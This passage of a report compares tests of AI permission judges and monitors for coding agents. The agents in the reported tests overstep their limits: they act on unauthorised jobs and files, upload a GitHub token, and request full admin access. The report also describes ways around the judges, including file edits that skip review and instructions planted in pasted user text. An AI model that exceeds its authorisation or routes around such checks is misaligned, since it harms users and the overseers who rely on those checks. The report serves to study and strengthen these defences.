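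Facts like these are worth adding because the surrounding program can check them itself. If an attacker plants a document that describes a repository as private, the program still gets the same answer from the hosting service.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the same project but gives no miss rates, so the figures come only from Anthropic's account. Neither company mentions who paid for the project, and Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents. Apollo describes an unsolved trade-off in which giving a judge more information can improve its decisions but also makes it slower, more expensive and more exposed to planted text. Apollo also considers it an open question what it means for a user to authorise an action when a task runs for hours or days.

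Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the equivalent mode of the coding agent Codex, carried out 5.83% of the attacks. OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published, which may have changed the result.

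An attack has to get past both the model and the judge:

successful attacks = share the agent obeys × share of those actions that the judge allows.

In this test, the Claude models carried out an average of 0.09% of the attacks without a judge, which would be about two in 2,160 attempts. Because the judge had hardly anything to block, the test provides almost no evidence about how well it works, though it provides a lot about how well these models resist planted instructions.

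Zero successes in 720 runs is also less precise than it sounds, because the ten runs of each scenario are far from independent. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with success in about 4% of scenarios. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep adjusting to the system they are attacking, whereas Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

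Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). Willison also writes that before the test results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

The text of a command doesn't always reveal what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a judge called CAPER that lets a command run first, looks at the effects and undoes them if it decides to block the command. This suits changes to files in a container but not most uses of a credential, because nobody can reliably undo a payment or a Slack message that a colleague has already read.

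### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a far worse result. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 128 deliberately vague requests. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel stale jobs on a shared cluster, restart unhealthy services or remove old stored files. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where the environment contained several similar jobs. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

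The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them touched an item it should have left alone. The judge in auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. It hardly changed the outcome, as the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks.

Ji and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. One reason is that Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where an agent occasionally went too far, whereas the 128 requests put permitted and forbidden items side by side so that going too far was easy.

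The two tests also define a harmful action differently. Anthropic counted actions that a colleague had refused or flagged, while Ji and colleagues counted any action on an item outside the rule, however ordinary it looked. In one set of requests, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, apparently because the second belongs to somebody else. A judge that can't see tool results may have no way to know that. The judge without tool results missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the user had named a single item, and 77.6% when the request was broadest. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacts to large batches of deletions instead of checking whether each target is authorised, though the mix of tasks explains part of the difference between the two rates.

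The last difference is that 93 of the 253 actions never went to the judge. They were edits to project files, which skip the judge under step 2. Of these edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 went through. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead.

This gap is real, but the test setup probably enlarged it. In the simulation, removing an entry from the list counted as deleting the stored file. With a real storage service, editing a local list deletes nothing. To delete the file, the agent would need to make a call with a credential, and that call would go to the judge. The gap matters more where project files control live systems, as they do in companies that define their servers in code.

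The results for the 160 actions that the judge did review are more relevant to the use of credentials. It missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%). That is still poor, and it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's examples. In one of them, the judge blocks an agent that guesses which job a user wants to cancel, but in the test, auto mode missed 17 of the 32 unauthorised cancellations.

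Another model, Claude Opus, decided whether each action was authorised. A person checked 50 of its decisions and disagreed with six. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 decisions would be disputed. Even if all 30 were harmless actions counted as misses, auto mode would still have missed about 76%. The test's age is a larger source of uncertainty, because Anthropic has changed auto mode's judge several times since April and no one has published a repeat of the test on the current version.

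### Asking about calls the agent never made

The result of most such tests depends on what the agent happens to try. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, removed this dependence by putting calls to the defence directly. They took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, generated thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need, and recorded which ones each defence would allow. They then weighted the calls by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person:

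open privilege = weight of the unneeded calls allowed / weight of all the unneeded calls.

A defence that blocks everything scores 0 on this measure, so they also counted refusals of calls that the task entitled the agent to make. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions:

| Defence | Open privilege | Attacks allowed | Legitimate calls refused | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
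| Auto mode | 0.30 | 74 of 581 | 1.3–2.5% | 3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 25 of 609 | 5.4% | 11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 16 of 609 | 32.3% | 21.6 points |
| Progent | 0.10 | 34 of 609 | 13.3% | None |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 46 of 609 | 29.4% | 35.1 points |

Permission Assistant, another AI judge, predicts whether a user would permit a call. In Progent, a model writes a list of allowed tools and values for each task and updates it as the task proceeds.

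Auto mode left about three times as much open to unauthorised calls as the others. It scored only slightly better than the 0.36 of a plain list of the tools each task needs, with no check on the values (lower is better). But it interfered least with legitimate calls. It also blocked more harmful calls more often than less harmful ones, so its score would rise to 0.54 if every call counted equally.

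The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic designed to stop destructive actions and leaks in coding work. AgentDojo's tasks concern bank accounts, travel and office messages, and an unneeded but harmless look at an account balance counts against a defence. The judge also saw each call without the steps that would normally precede it. Even so, it allowed 74 of 581 calls that would achieve an attacker's goal, or nearly 13%. This is consistent with the zero successes in 720 attempts, because current models seldom obey the planted instruction. When one does, the judge is a weaker barrier than that result suggests.

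Sharma and colleagues got the agent to propose a given call by putting an instruction in its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, which shows how much the judge relies on the user's messages. That is mostly appropriate, since the user is entitled to authorise actions. But people also paste emails and web pages into their messages, and instructions planted in pasted text would presumably look like the user's own.

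### Which results concern credentials

None of these tests isolates credentials, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for credential exploration. The tests differ in how close they come.

| Result | Connection to credentials |
|---|---|
| 5.7% of synthetic leaks missed | Some of the attempts put credentials in web addresses; others sent different data |
| 17% of overeager actions missed | Actions in general; Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token |
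| 89% of dangerous commands blocked | Commands in general |
| 7% of Apollo's attacks missed | One of the three sets concerned leaks of data |
| No successes in 720 attempts | Credential phishing was one goal, along with fraud and data theft |
| 81% missed by Ji and colleagues | No leaks; actions on the wrong branches, jobs, services or files |
| 0.30 in *Ajar* | Unneeded use of accounts that the agent may use, including the calls that AgentDojo's planted attacks aim for |

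The judge does best when data leaves the company, as the token does in case A. A request that sends a password to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user said. Anthropic has since made this category stricter, and the judge should now never approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it.

An AI judge does worst at in-scope misuse, because users often leave unclear exactly what they have authorised. It can still help when an action clearly exceeds the request. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

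### Reviewing agents afterwards at OpenAI

A judge that doesn't delay the agent can take longer and read more. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews its internal coding agents after they act. It uses one of OpenAI's most capable models and, unlike Anthropic's judge, reads the agent's reasoning and everything the agent saw. OpenAI says the monitor covers 99.9% of this internal coding traffic.

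IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for rare problems such as an agent that consistently schemes against its users. About 1,000 sessions, or at most about one in 10,000, triggered moderate-level alerts, few enough for people to examine each one. Many of these were tests by OpenAI staff.

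OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't. But employees report only what they notice, and OpenAI gives no miss rate comparable with Anthropic's. A low number of alerts could therefore mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehaviour. The alerts cover misbehaviour in general, with no separate count for credentials.

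The main limit is that the monitor reviews actions only after they happen. A review can lead someone to revoke a token that an agent has leaked or misused, but the message or payment will already have gone out. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.
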